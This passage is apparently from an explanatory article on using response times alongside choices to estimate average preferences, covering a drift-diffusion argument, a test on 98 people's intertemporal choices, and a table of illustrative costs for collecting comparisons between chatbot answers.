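As a strong preference gets stronger, choice probabilities barely change, but response times keep falling. The method therefore replaces each choice with a positive or negative number whose size depends on the response time. The average of these numbers over people gives the average difference in utility. With unlimited data, the distortion ratio falls to 1. Choices alone can't guarantee a ratio below about κ/2 when κ is large.

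The method estimates $b$ mainly from the fastest responses, so accidental clicks could badly distort the estimate. It also assumes that everyone has the same $b$, so it could mistake a cautious person's slow answer for a weak preference. In principle, response times could help test that assumption. If the 30% who seem to prefer B by 6 units really preferred it by only 2 but chose three times as sharply, they would take nine times as long under the drift-diffusion model as they would if they really preferred it by 6. This comparison still assumes that evidence accumulates with equal noise in everyone.

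Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They averaged the taste weights fitted to each person separately, then tried to recover this average from up to 5,000 anonymous choices. The estimate was about 4 degrees from the target direction with response times and 6 to 7 degrees with choices alone. The improvement was small because pooling had caused little distortion. Comparing two long texts would be a harder test, since differences in reading speed could hide differences in how long people take to decide.

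### What the extra data would cost

Suppose a project collects 10,000 comparisons between two chatbot answers, and each answer takes a minute to read. These invented figures give a rough idea of the cost of each change:

| Change | Reading time | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333 hours | – |
| "No preference" button | 333 hours | More comparisons to replace those without a choice |
| Repeating a tenth of the comparisons | 367 hours | A way to find the same people again |
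| Repeating every comparison once | 667 hours | The same |
| A third answer to every prompt | 500 hours | A model that allows for different tastes |
| Recording response times | 333 hours | An interface that separates reading from deciding |

The button and the timer are easy enough to include from the start. Repeating questions is more practical if the project repeats only a small set of prompts, so that it can collect enough answers per question to measure disagreement. Projects that keep judges anonymous may be unable to repeat questions, but they can still record response times. They have to do this while collecting the choices, because the times can't be reconstructed later.
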